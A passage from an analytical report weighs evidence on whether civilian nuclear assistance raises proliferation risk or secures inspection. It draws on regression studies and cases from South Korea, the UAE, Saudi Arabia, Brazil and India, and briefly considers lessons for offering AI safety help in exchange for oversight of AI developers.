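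Hymans (2011) doubts even the premise that help builds technical capacity for weapons, arguing that civil nuclear cooperation may often "subtly but seriously" hamper the growth of that capacity in developing countries. If so, the number of agreements a country has signed is a poor measure of what it can do. An agreement may deliver a great deal, deliver nothing, or train physicists who then pursue other work.

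### Countries with power reactors

Miller looks instead at power reactors. A nuclear energy programme is a large commitment that usually ties the recipient to foreign suppliers for years. Most power reactors use ordinary water and low-enriched uranium fuel. When Miller wrote, only twelve countries made the fuel rods for such reactors, while thirty-one had nuclear energy programmes. Eleven of the twelve producers belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are supposed to require safeguards on their exports.

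His data run from 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, to 2000. He counts a state as pursuing nuclear weapons once it has taken an important step towards getting them, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology that has no other use. The number of weapons programmes in the table follows from the annual rates Miller reports.

| Country's situation in a given year | Observations | Weapons programmes begun | Annual rate |
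|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with a running reactor were slightly less likely than countries without one to start a weapons programme. When Miller also counts reactors under construction, countries with an energy programme were about two and a half times as likely as those without to start a weapons programme. If these rates stayed constant, the chance over twenty years would be roughly 10% for a country with an energy programme and 4% for a country without.

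Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which could make a weapons programme feasible with or without the reactor. Miller therefore ran three regressions for each of three measures of an energy programme. He first accounted only for the passage of time, then for income and industrial capacity, and then for political conditions such as rivalries, recent military disputes and alliances with nuclear powers. Seven of the nine estimates were negative, which would mean that energy programmes reduce the chance of a weapons programme, but none of the nine was statistically distinguishable from zero.

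For the broader measure, which includes reactors under construction, the odds ratio after accounting for income and industry is 1.4, meaning 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. The ratio for industrial capacity in the same regression is 7.24. Miller also ran 24 more regressions, adding the economic and political variables one at a time. Energy programmes had a statistically significant positive effect in one of them, and that effect disappeared when he accounted for industrial capacity.

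These results are evidence against a strong effect, but much weaker evidence that there is no effect, because the comparison rests on fifteen weapons programmes. A rough calculation from the raw counts for the broader measure gives an odds ratio of about 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 8. The unadjusted data are therefore compatible with anything from a small protective effect to an eightfold increase in the odds. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power, but replies that this would be a serious concern if the estimates were large, positive and imprecise, whereas most of his are small and negative. That is a fair answer for running reactors, but less reassuring for the broader measure before he adds controls.

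A country that refrains from a weapons programme may still be able to start one. According to data Miller cites, 21 countries built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. He accepts that this outcome is imperfect, though a country that is able to build a bomb can't start a nuclear war until it has built one.

### Suspicion and sanctions

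Miller thinks that power reactors make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. Reactors are easy to watch and usually come with safeguards, and their owners buy parts from foreign companies. A country that depends on imported fuel also has more to lose if suppliers cut it off.

To test whether reactors attract scrutiny, he used sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of fifteen countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8% of assessments when the country had a power reactor running or under construction, and in 51.5% when it did not. They overestimated it in 48.1% of assessments with a reactor and 15.2% without. About 37% of assessments were therefore correct with a reactor and 33% without.

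Reactors thus made the analysts much more suspicious but barely more accurate. A party deciding whether to open itself to outsiders might reasonably worry about this, since visible activity can lead to false accusations as well as justified ones. However, the assessments came from intelligence agencies, and inspectors with proper access may do better. Governments also choose what to declassify and may be slow to release their worst failures.

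The United States imposed sanctions in 29% of the years in which countries with a nuclear energy programme were pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 8.9% for countries without an energy programme. The difference remained after Miller accounted for each country's relationship with the United States and for the tougher American laws of the later 1970s.

His evidence that sanctions also hurt these countries more comes from case histories, mainly of Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea. Because all four were allies or friends of the United States, he treats them as a check on whether the explanation is plausible, not as a firm test.

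Miller's regressions estimate only the net effect of the technical push and the political restraint. A net effect near zero could mean that two strong forces cancel out or that both are weak. He left treaty membership out of his main regressions because an energy programme might affect the chance of a weapons programme partly by leading a country to join the NPT. That is sensible for estimating the total effect of having reactors, but it means the main results can't show how much of the restraint came from international inspection and how much from American spying or the threat of losing fuel.

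### How much depends on a few countries

Miller's borderline finding on reactors under construction depends heavily on Iran, a debatable case. Iran began building a power reactor at Bushehr in 1975, stopped during its war with Iraq, and started its weapons programme while the site was idle. Miller classifies it as a country with a reactor under construction. When he drops Iran from the simplest regression on that measure, the estimated effect falls by about a quarter and the p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce such a result, rises from 0.09 to 0.26.

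Pakistan's first power reactor started running eleven months after its weapons programme began, so dating the programme a year later would reverse the order. Of the 17 countries that sought weapons between 1954 and 2009, only Argentina already had a power reactor running when it began seeking them, and historians disagree about whether Argentina ever intended to build a bomb. Miller repeated his analysis with two other scholars' lists of weapons programmes and again found no significant effect once he accounted for wealth and industry.

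Even fewer states acquired weapons. Of the nine countries that had an energy programme at the end of their pursuit, four got the bomb (44%). Of the eight that had none, three did (37.5%). North Korea could belong in either group, because an international consortium began building a power reactor there in 2002 but halted work the next year, before the first North Korean nuclear test in 2006. Moving North Korea into the energy group changes the rates to 50% and about 29%, which widens the gap from seven percentage points to 21. With another scholar's dates, the countries without energy programmes succeeded more often, but not if North Korea is counted in the energy group.

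This fragility should also reduce confidence in positive findings. Miller cites a count of more than thirty reported statistically significant predictors of nuclear proliferation, which is more than the number of weapons programmes there have been. With so few cases, a researcher who tries enough variables will find some that fit by chance. Fuhrmann's sample of 2,000 agreements is large, but it doesn't increase the number of weapons programmes available to study.

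### Who asks for help, and who gets it

States that want nuclear weapons have a reason to seek civilian nuclear technology, so comparing states with and without assistance can make the technology look more dangerous than it is. Suppose that 20 of 100 states privately want nuclear weapons. Whether or not they get help, one in five of those 20 will start a weapons programme and none of the other 80 will. The 20 try harder to get help, so 15 of them obtain it, compared with 20 of the other 80. Of the 35 states with help, 3 start a weapons programme (8.6%), and of the 65 without help, 1 does (1.5%). Help appears to make a programme more than five times as likely, although it has no effect in this example.

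Researchers can account for motives they can measure, such as a history of military disputes, but not for what a head of government has privately decided. Miller compares each country's reactors in one year with its weapons decisions in the next, which guards against some confusion between cause and effect. This doesn't help much if a leader orders a reactor with a bomb in mind and waits ten years to order the bomb.

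Suppliers also choose whom to help. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann used his data on agreements to show that states provide nuclear help mostly for strategic reasons. He found very little support for the rival explanation that suppliers follow norms against proliferation. This makes it less likely that suppliers systematically kept technology away from risky states, which would have made help look safer than it is. But a strategically valuable partner may well be in a dangerous region and have its own reasons for wanting a bomb.

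Countries whose policies differ from those of the United States become more likely to receive IAEA technical cooperation after they make significant concessions on nuclear matters, and also while they sit on the agency's Board of Governors. The data would look the same whether these countries made the concessions because they expected help in exchange, or had already decided to change course and received the help as a bonus.

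Miller considers whether selection could explain his result. If the United States had stopped the riskiest countries from building reactors, energy programmes would look safer than they are. He finds that outsiders prevented construction in only one country, Libya, which already had a weapons programme by then. Countries with reactors might also be easier to pressure. They were more likely than other countries to have a nuclear-armed ally, but they were less open to trade and less likely to receive American aid. These checks weaken the objection, but Miller says they can't rule it out, because reactors can't be assigned to countries at random.

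### Joining agreements and admitting inspectors

None of the studies discussed so far measures whether states accepted inspection. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, comes closer by examining whether the prospect of help led states to join non-proliferation agreements, the most important of which is the NPT. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining such agreements. Gibbons concludes from studies of governments' decisions that nuclear technology was effective in persuading states to join, and that research on weapons programmes has drawn attention away from this benefit.

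Gibbons's evidence consists of case studies, so it gives no estimate of how many states would have stayed out of the NPT without the offer. Unlike a regression on treaty dates, however, case studies can show what ministers and officials weighed when they decided. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt, for example, joined partly to obtain technology from Western suppliers.

Gibbons and Fuhrmann can both be right, since help might bring ten states under inspection and later lead one of them to start a weapons programme. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the ten would have sought weapons outside inspection, and on whether inspectors catch the one that does. Gibbons argues that membership gives states more to lose if they later decide to build weapons. Fuhrmann's finding suggests that this deterrent may not always outweigh the added ability to build them.

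The Additional Protocol would be the best nuclear comparison for the AI proposals, because it is voluntary and more intrusive than ordinary safeguards. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force but no Additional Protocol at the end of 2024. Comparing them with the adopters would give researchers a much larger sample than fifteen weapons programmes do.

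American law requires a cooperation agreement, known as a Section 123 agreement, before major nuclear exports. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists which countries with an active agreement have adopted the protocol. A high adoption rate would not by itself show that these countries adopted it because they were offered American technology, since many are close allies of the United States and might have adopted it anyway. One would also need to know whether they adopted the protocol before or after the offer, and what similar countries did without an offer.

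A list of signed agreements also leaves out offers that failed. In The Foreign Service Journal (2026), a former head of the State Department bureau that negotiates these agreements recalls trying repeatedly to persuade Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and to give up producing its own fissile material. The Saudis refused both. When the two governments later announced that they had completed negotiations on nuclear cooperation, press coverage mentioned neither condition. If the final agreement lacks them, the data will list Saudi Arabia as a country that received help without accepting the protocol, but won't record that the United States had asked it to accept and been refused.

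Saudi Arabia's refusal is informative because the technology it was offered was valuable. A good study of adoption would include such refusals, along with what each state could get from other suppliers. Egypt, which joined the NPT hoping for Western technology, now buys from Russia and China and has not accepted the protocol. Gibbons warns that suppliers who care less about proliferation could weaken the whole system if they offer better technology or easier terms. In the acceptance condition, such offers would raise V₀, the value of what the recipient can get elsewhere.

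### What carries over to AI

Miller suggests a reason why cooperation agreements and IAEA help might raise the risk of proliferation when energy programmes don't. An energy programme is large and attracts attention, and losing it would do a government serious harm. Losing a training course or a small IAEA project would do little harm, and the government's scientists would keep what they had learned.

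If that is right, the worst thing to offer is a modest amount of lasting expertise, because it makes the recipient more capable and leaves the supplier with almost nothing to withdraw. Safety knowledge would often take this form, whereas computing power is more like reactor fuel, which the supplier can cut off. Whether sharing lasting safety knowledge is dangerous depends on how much it adds to an AI system's power, which can't be determined from data about reactors.

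Even the reactor-fuel version needed enforcement. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programmes. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests took priority. South Africa's leaders believed that sanctions would continue over apartheid even if they gave up the bomb. Miller concludes that keeping nuclear energy separate from nuclear weapons depends heavily on the threat or use of costly sanctions. An AI supplier that won't cut off friendly customers shouldn't expect similar restraint from them.

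The estimates themselves can't be applied to AI. A state can run power stations for decades without moving towards a bomb, so researchers can treat a weapons programme as a separate and fairly rare decision. But an AI developer's most dangerous system may be its next product, so AI has no obvious equivalent of "began a weapons programme". An odds ratio of 1.4 for reactors also doesn't help predict how a company would use a new training method.

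A better data set is also unlikely to arrive in time. There are probably fewer leading AI developers than the 17 countries that sought nuclear weapons after 1954, and decades of research on those countries have not settled the nuclear debate. Evidence about whether an offer can secure inspection will have to come mostly from individual negotiations, where researchers can at least examine what the recipient wanted, who else was selling it, and what happened when the supplier insisted on its terms.

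## Cases in which nuclear cooperation was offered for inspection

The largest of these negotiations produced the NPT. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from reaching states that didn't already have it. Their talks had covered only weapons. Once other governments joined the negotiations, many objected that the draft would permanently divide the world into five nuclear powers and everyone else, and they wanted something in return for accepting this division.

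In their case study of the treaty, Stafford and Trager recount that the United States and the Soviet Union particularly wanted to bring in several countries that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade. These countries had the most to give up by signing, and they insisted on guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967. The version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 included a promise of technological exchange in Article IV. Article III, which imposed the inspections, also required that they not hamper members' economic and technological development.

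The political scientist Dane Swango denies that this was a trade of technology for restraint. He argues that the United States did not commit itself in 1968 to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share technology with some states outside the treaty, so the technology was hardly a reward for joining. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of peaceful help was essential to winning over the countries that would have to forgo the bomb. They can cite Swango himself, who writes that non-aligned states and the superpowers' own allies said they could not join such an unequal system without getting something in return.

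Both accounts can be true, because Swango describes what the United States promised and Stafford and Trager describe what other governments demanded. Those governments asked for a firm promise, got a vague one, and mostly signed anyway. That suggests the promise mattered to them, but the nuclear powers also offered a disarmament pledge and security guarantees, so the effect of Article IV is hard to isolate.

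The United States and Britain may have done more to win acceptance of inspection by offering to be inspected themselves than by offering technology. West Germany, Japan and other countries with nuclear industries feared that inspectors would expose their commercial secrets while competitors in the nuclear-armed states faced no inspection. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. Both governments were trying to lower the cost of inspection, C in the acceptance condition, by accepting it themselves. More technical help would have done little for countries that already had the technology and wanted to protect it.

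### Full safeguards as a condition of supply

The NPT allowed its members to sell a reactor to a country outside the treaty as long as inspectors monitored that reactor and its fuel, even if the buyer ran other plants with no inspection. After India's 1974 test, suppliers began to demand full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material. Canada adopted this rule in 1976 and the United States wrote it into law in 1978. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began meeting in 1975, did not make it a common condition until 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

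In the intervening years a buyer could sometimes find a less demanding supplier. The American law applied to existing customers, including India, which ran two American-built power reactors at Tarapur. India refused full-scope safeguards. In 1982 the United States agreed to let France take over the fuel supply, so the reactors kept running. Inspectors could still visit Tarapur, but the supply condition had not given them access to the rest of India's programme.

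American law now gives the supplier several other rights. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns for stricter controls on weapons, lists the nine conditions that a Section 123 agreement must meet. For example, the United States can demand its exports back if the recipient breaks its safeguards agreement, and the recipient needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material it receives. The president may waive any of these conditions, but both houses of Congress must then vote to approve the agreement.

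Gibbons credits conditional supply with bringing states into the treaty. But a country that has already joined concedes nothing new by accepting full-scope safeguards, because the treaty requires them. Recent bargaining has therefore been about the Additional Protocol, which the treaty does not require, and about whether the buyer may enrich uranium.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea started secret work on a bomb in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of the two army divisions it had stationed there. It arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant that could have supplied plutonium. It was also buying power reactors from American and Canadian companies and needed foreign loans to pay for them.

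Canada had no alliance with South Korea to use as leverage. After India's nuclear test, it refused to sell South Korea a power reactor unless South Korea ratified the NPT, which it did in April 1975. Few cases come closer to a supplier obtaining inspection in return for a reactor. But the United States was also urging ratification, and South Vietnam was collapsing that month, which gave the South Korean government another reason to maintain good relations with the friendly governments it still had.

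South Korea continued its weapons effort after ratifying the treaty. It kept its contract for the French plant, which the treaty allowed as long as inspectors had access to the plant. The government at first refused American requests to cancel the contract, even though financing for its next American reactor was in doubt. In December 1975 the American ambassador warned that the two countries' political and security partnership was also at risk, and South Korea gave up the plant the following month.

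This order of events suggests that the offer of a reactor could persuade South Korea to accept inspectors, but that it took a threat to the alliance to get the country to give up the means to produce plutonium. The evidence is not conclusive, because the same American officials threatened both the financing and the alliance, and the pressure over financing may have needed a few months to work.

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It ratified the NPT in 1970, and the IAEA inspected its facilities, including a Canadian research reactor well suited to producing plutonium. Taiwan also depended on the United States for reactor fuel and protection from China. When signs of reprocessing work appeared in 1976, the United States made Taiwan promise to stop, and the next year it pressed Taiwan to dismantle equipment. The work later resumed. In 1988 the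 deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute defected to the United States with details of the programme, and the United States then made Taiwan shut down the reactor.

By 1988 the threat to Taiwan's nuclear fuel supply had become very serious, because nuclear power provided about half of its electricity. The alliance had also formally weakened, since the United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980. Taiwan's case is therefore slightly better evidence than South Korea's in 1975 that control of fuel gives leverage. But Taiwan still relied on American weapons and hoped that American forces would come if China attacked, so the effect of the fuel threat cannot be separated from that of the alliance.

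Both governments pursued a bomb while inspectors were already at work in their countries, or soon would be. Getting each government to give up its weapons programme was a separate task from getting it to accept inspection, and took much more pressure. Threatening an ally is also risky for the supplier. South Korea had wanted a bomb partly because it doubted American protection, so a threat to withdraw that protection could have made it want one more. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary concludes from case studies that Washington may have to take risks of its own if it wants a country to believe the whole relationship is at stake.

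### The United Arab Emirates accepts

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wanted nuclear power to meet fast-growing demand for electricity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, UAE officials expected to need 40 gigawatts of capacity by 2020, up from 16, and thought their available natural gas would not be enough. A Section 123 agreement would let American companies supply the UAE with reactors, fuel and training.

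In return, the UAE became the first country to bind itself in such an agreement to forgo both enrichment and reprocessing. If it breaks that promise, the United States can end cooperation and demand its exports back. President Barack Obama's message to Congress, printed with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), states that the UAE also had to bring the Additional Protocol, which provides for inspections, into force before the United States would license any exports under the agreement. The agreement took effect in December 2009 and the protocol on 20 December 2010.

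The UAE probably gave up little by accepting the terms, however. It had announced in 2008, before the two governments signed anything binding, that it would buy its fuel abroad and do without enrichment, so the agreement turned an existing policy into a legal duty. It had no nuclear material under safeguards at the time, so it had no established programme whose secrets inspectors might expose. Both C and R were small in the acceptance condition.

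The UAE also had reasons beyond electricity to reassure Washington. Until 2004 it had been a transit point for Pakistan's purchases of equipment for nuclear weapons, according to the Washington Institute (2009), and some members of Congress worried about its trade with Iran. It was also buying American arms. The Bush administration notified Congress of more than $19.4 billion in potential sales in 2007 and 2008, and the Obama administration added $8.8 billion over the next two years. The nuclear agreement did not make those sales depend on inspection, but the UAE may have accepted strict nuclear terms for the sake of its wider relationship with the United States.

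South Korea's state utility, KEPCO, won the contract to build the reactors, and a South Korean bank agreed to lend $10 billion for them. The UAE still needed the American agreement, because KEPCO's design derived from an American one and used American components. The United States could therefore set inspection terms for a plant that South Korea built.

### Saudi Arabia holds out

Saudi Arabia negotiated with the United States for more than a decade and refused throughout to accept the Additional Protocol or a ban on enrichment and reprocessing. The United States gave way and signed an agreement in July 2026 that contains neither condition.

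The agreement runs for 30 years and provides for American reactors costing tens of billions of dollars. It could also allow uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia, but only if the two governments agree in writing after spending two years studying whether an enrichment plant makes commercial sense. Enrichment would at first be limited to 5% uranium-235, which is normal for power reactors. After another study, the limit could rise to 20%, a level at which most of the work needed to reach weapons-grade uranium is already done.

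Americans might build and operate a "black box" plant so that Saudi staff never see how the centrifuges work. If the study instead concludes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia would be free after ten years to pursue it alone or with another partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). The relevant details may be in two side letters that remain classified.

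The two countries negotiated their own safeguards agreement instead of using the protocol, and the IAEA would carry it out. Saudi Arabia would list the sites where joint activities take place, describe the buildings, report relevant imports and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. Inspectors could take environmental samples at those sites. They would have to give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit, or two hours if they were already on the site. The IAEA's board must approve the agreement before any joint activity can begin.

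| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's earlier position | Had already decided to buy fuel abroad | Wanted the entire fuel cycle at home |
| Enrichment | Forbidden | Possible after a joint study and written agreement |
| Additional Protocol | In force before American exports | Not required |
| Short-notice access | Extends to undeclared locations | Only at sites covered by the agreement |

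Under Emirati terms, the agreement would require Saudi Arabia to give up far more than the UAE did. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". A government that wants to keep that option has a strong reason to refuse both a ban on enrichment and a right for inspectors to look for undeclared work. A better reactor contract might not have changed Saudi Arabia's answer, because it wouldn't have removed the fear of Iran.

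#### What inspectors could and could not see

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has defended the arrangement. In September he called the protocol the "ideal setup" but expected the IAEA to receive "very, very similar" powers over enrichment, reprocessing and uranium conversion (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). In November he called the result "very satisfactory" for this particular agreement. *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, the Reuters report of that remark published by The Jerusalem Post, notes that Grossi is running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him.

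His judgement is still reasonable if the new arrangement is compared with what inspectors could do before. Saudi Arabia long had a reduced form of safeguards meant for countries with almost no nuclear material, and it moved to a full comprehensive agreement only in 2024. The new arrangement would add short-notice visits and more information.

Critics compare the agreement with the Additional Protocol. In a November 2026 brief urging senators to reject the agreement, the Arms Control Association objects that it would give the IAEA no assured access to undeclared sites, no access to uranium mines or mills, and no right to take environmental samples across wide areas. Inspectors also could not visit research sites that held no nuclear material.

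Suppose Saudi engineers learned something about centrifuges from the joint study and set up a workshop to build their own. Until uranium arrived, the workshop would fall outside both the comprehensive agreement and the new one. If inspectors became suspicious and a visit to a covered site didn't settle the matter, the United States and Saudi Arabia would have to consult the IAEA about what to do next, but they would not have to open the workshop. Under the protocol, by contrast, the IAEA could ask to see it.

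Grossi and the critics therefore disagree less than the headlines suggest. The arrangement looks fairly strong against diversion from a declared plant but weak against a secret plant. Because the main danger of an enrichment plant is that people will copy it elsewhere, the critics seem to have the stronger case that these inspections are inadequate for the help on offer.

#### The agreement in Congress

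President Donald Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. It takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a joint resolution to block it, which the president could veto. House Democrats introduced such a resolution in September (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*), and Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced one on 15 October.

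At the start of December the two senators expected a vote within days. Reuters' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) judged the resolution unlikely to pass both houses, which Republicans control until January. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expects the agreement to come into force later in December. The sponsors have promised to keep trying to stop the agreement or add restrictions after Democrats take over Congress in January. Congress has imposed such restrictions before, when it made export licences for China depend on certification that China was meeting certain conditions.

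Trump has also demanded that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, though the nuclear agreement does not require this. If he enforces the demand, American nuclear help will depend on Saudi diplomacy towards Israel but not on the Additional Protocol. A supplier has limited leverage and must divide it between inspection and its other aims.

### Why Brazil still refuses the protocol

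Brazil belongs to the NPT, admits IAEA inspectors and runs a joint inspection agency with Argentina. Yet it has refused the Additional Protocol since the IAEA adopted the model text in 1997, and a lack of nuclear help is not the reason.

Brazil's 2008 defence strategy rules out accepting further obligations under the NPT until the nuclear powers make progress on their own disarmament. Brazil also wants to protect its technology. Its navy developed centrifuges largely in secret, and in 2004 Brazil argued with the IAEA over screens that hid the machines from inspectors at its enrichment plant in Resende. They agreed on a procedure that let the agency check the uranium without a full view of the centrifuges. The navy is also developing a submarine reactor, which it is reluctant to show to foreigners.

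More nuclear assistance would resolve neither of Brazil's objections. A foreign supplier can't disarm Russia or the United States, and the Additional Protocol would still give inspectors more access to research and centrifuge manufacturing, where Brazil's most valuable secrets are. Brazil also already enriches uranium, so it would gain less from an offer of nuclear technology than the UAE did. An offer would have to raise V by a very large amount to make up for C.

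Suppliers have put little pressure on Brazil to accept the protocol, though. The United States concluded a Section 123 agreement with Brazil in the late 1990s without requiring it, and France later agreed to help with the non-nuclear parts of the submarine. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology in 2011, it asked buyers to have the protocol in force, but allowed a regional inspection arrangement in the meantime, which Brazil and Argentina already had. Brazil's case is therefore good evidence that unconditional help does not lead to deeper inspection, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if every supplier required the protocol.

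### Whether competition lowers the price

In the acceptance condition, a good offer from a rival supplier raises V₀, which limits how much inspection any one supplier can demand. Several of these cases fit this reasoning. India kept facilities closed to inspection because France would fuel Tarapur. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) warned that state-owned companies were seeking Saudi business without asking for the Emirati terms, and recommended that the United States accept weaker terms. Companies from Russia, China, France and South Korea have since competed to build the first two Saudi power reactors.

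In a document quoted by All Israel News, the Trump administration made a similar argument to Congress, blaming past "inaction and indecision" for gains by America's competitors. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) likewise lists access for American companies near the top of the benefits. But strict inspection terms may not cause most lost sales. War on the Rocks agrees that rivals refused to match the Emirati terms, but cautions that these terms are not the only reason Russia and China have won contracts, and mentions generous financing. Looser terms may not win many sales either. The United States reached a nuclear agreement with India in 2008 after similar promises to American industry, and no American company has sold India a reactor since.

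Competition also explains the Saudi concession on reactors much better than the one on enrichment. Several countries will sell a reactor. Russia and China already cooperate with Saudi Arabia on nuclear energy, but neither has given it enrichment technology. The Arms Control Association notes that both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and should follow its 2011 rule. It also notes that Russia's state company prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor, which gives the company a commercial reason not to help customers make their own. The 2011 rule is not binding, so either country could still decide to supply the technology, but the United States appears to have loosened its terms most on enrichment, where it faced the least competition.

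Having rival suppliers doesn't always help a buyer resist inspection. France was willing to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant in 1975, but it could not replace the American troops South Korea depended on. The UAE had several bidders in 2009 and still accepted the strictest terms, because it had little to lose by them. Competition seems to matter most when the buyer dislikes inspection, can get a similar good elsewhere, and doesn't depend on the demanding supplier for something more important.

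The terms one buyer accepts can also affect another's. The 2009 agreement assures the UAE that its terms will be no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, so the Saudi agreement gives the Emiratis grounds to reopen theirs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* raises the question of whether they will seek the same relaxation. Reopening the agreement would not automatically end inspections, because the UAE's Additional Protocol is a separate agreement with the IAEA. A 2009 UAE law also bans enrichment. The next country to negotiate with Washington will have made no such commitments and can ask for the Saudi terms from the start.

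## Cases in which civilian nuclear help served weapons programmes

South Korea, the UAE and Saudi Arabia bargained over conditions before a supplier would help them. India, Iraq, Iran and Syria had already received civilian nuclear help when outsiders learned of their other nuclear work. Statistical studies disagree about whether such help raises the risk of a weapons programme on average, but in these four cases we can ask what the help contributed and whether inspectors noticed the other work in time.

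### How peaceful help becomes military ability

Civilian nuclear help serves weapons programmes most directly by providing facilities and material. A research reactor produces some plutonium whatever its owner bought it for, and a state that controls the used fuel can decide later whether to use that plutonium for weapons.

Trained people are harder to track. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, reviewed the IAEA's technical cooperation in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009). Officials from the Energy Department and its laboratories warned GAO that even skills the IAEA did not class as sensitive, such as handling radioactive materials, could be useful in weapons work. The IAEA was then awarding about 1,600 fellowships a year for study abroad, and had no system for checking whether former fellows were still doing peaceful research.

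Civilian projects can also give a government a respectable reason to ask for things it wants for another purpose. In 2006 Iran asked the IAEA to support a project called "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". Iran said the reactor, at Arak, would make medical isotopes, but it could also have produced plutonium for weapons. The IAEA's staff approved the request, but its Board turned it down after the United States and other members objected. Even if Iran sincerely wanted a safer reactor, that reactor would have produced the same plutonium, and expert help with safety might have brought it into operation sooner.

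### India and the CIRUS reactor

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as development aid. India provided the site, labour and local materials. Canada paid for the design, manufacture and supervision, trained Indian staff and sent experts, according to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the agreement. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not exist yet, so no international inspector could check that it did.

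Canada negotiated some checks four years later, in a secret letter to Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru. A Canadian diplomat showed the letter to an American official, who was not allowed to keep a copy but recorded its terms in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960). Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements. India's own Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two countries would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, though the drafters admitted that nobody could distinguish it from plutonium made with Indian fuel in the same reactor.

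The American replied that Canada had no safeguards at all. The Canadian thought this too harsh, but he also disliked the terms and explained how they had come about. The 1956 agreement contained no safeguards to build on, and by the time the subject came up, Canada was too "enmeshed" in the project to insist on them. Indian engineers might have finished the reactor alone, using only Indian fuel, and Canadian officials feared that it would then fail and damage Canada's reputation. Canada had committed most of its help before asking for inspection, and by 1960 it, like India, needed the project to succeed.

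The United States sold India the heavy water that CIRUS needed to run, on equally loose terms. Richelson, in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, documents that the CIA was exploring the possibility of an Indian bomb as early as 1958. Yet the heavy-water contract of March 1960 required only that India use the water for research into, and the use of, atomic energy "for peaceful purposes". It did not rule out a nuclear explosion for some civilian purpose. A State Department (1970) telegram sets out the American view that no one could distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosive from a weapon, so using CIRUS plutonium in any nuclear explosive would break the contract. The United States told India this in November 1970, ten years after signing, and India disagreed.

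#### Warnings before the test

Canadian experts had become suspicious by 1968 and told American diplomats that India had run reactor fuel in a way that suited weapons plutonium, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. India later stopped releasing figures on its plutonium production, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned it not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. Canada's main formal remedy was the joint audit, which counted fuel and could not have shown what India intended.

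Years of cooperation also made some people too trusting. Lorne Gray, the Canadian nuclear chief who had negotiated with India over CIRUS, visited in the early 1970s and came home convinced there was "no chance" of a test while his Indian counterpart and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi remained in office. An American attaché suspected that the counterpart had misled Gray, according to declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). In 1973 an American scientific representative in India correctly began to suspect that India was preparing a test after the director of the main research centre refused him access for an experiment that India's Atomic Energy Commission had already approved. American intelligence agencies treated the subject as a low priority and wrote less about it in the 20 months before the test.

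India exploded its device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. That day, in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, the American diplomat Schneider (1974) found "no dissimulation" in Indian officials' statements about their nuclear policy, because they had openly said that they were studying peaceful explosions.

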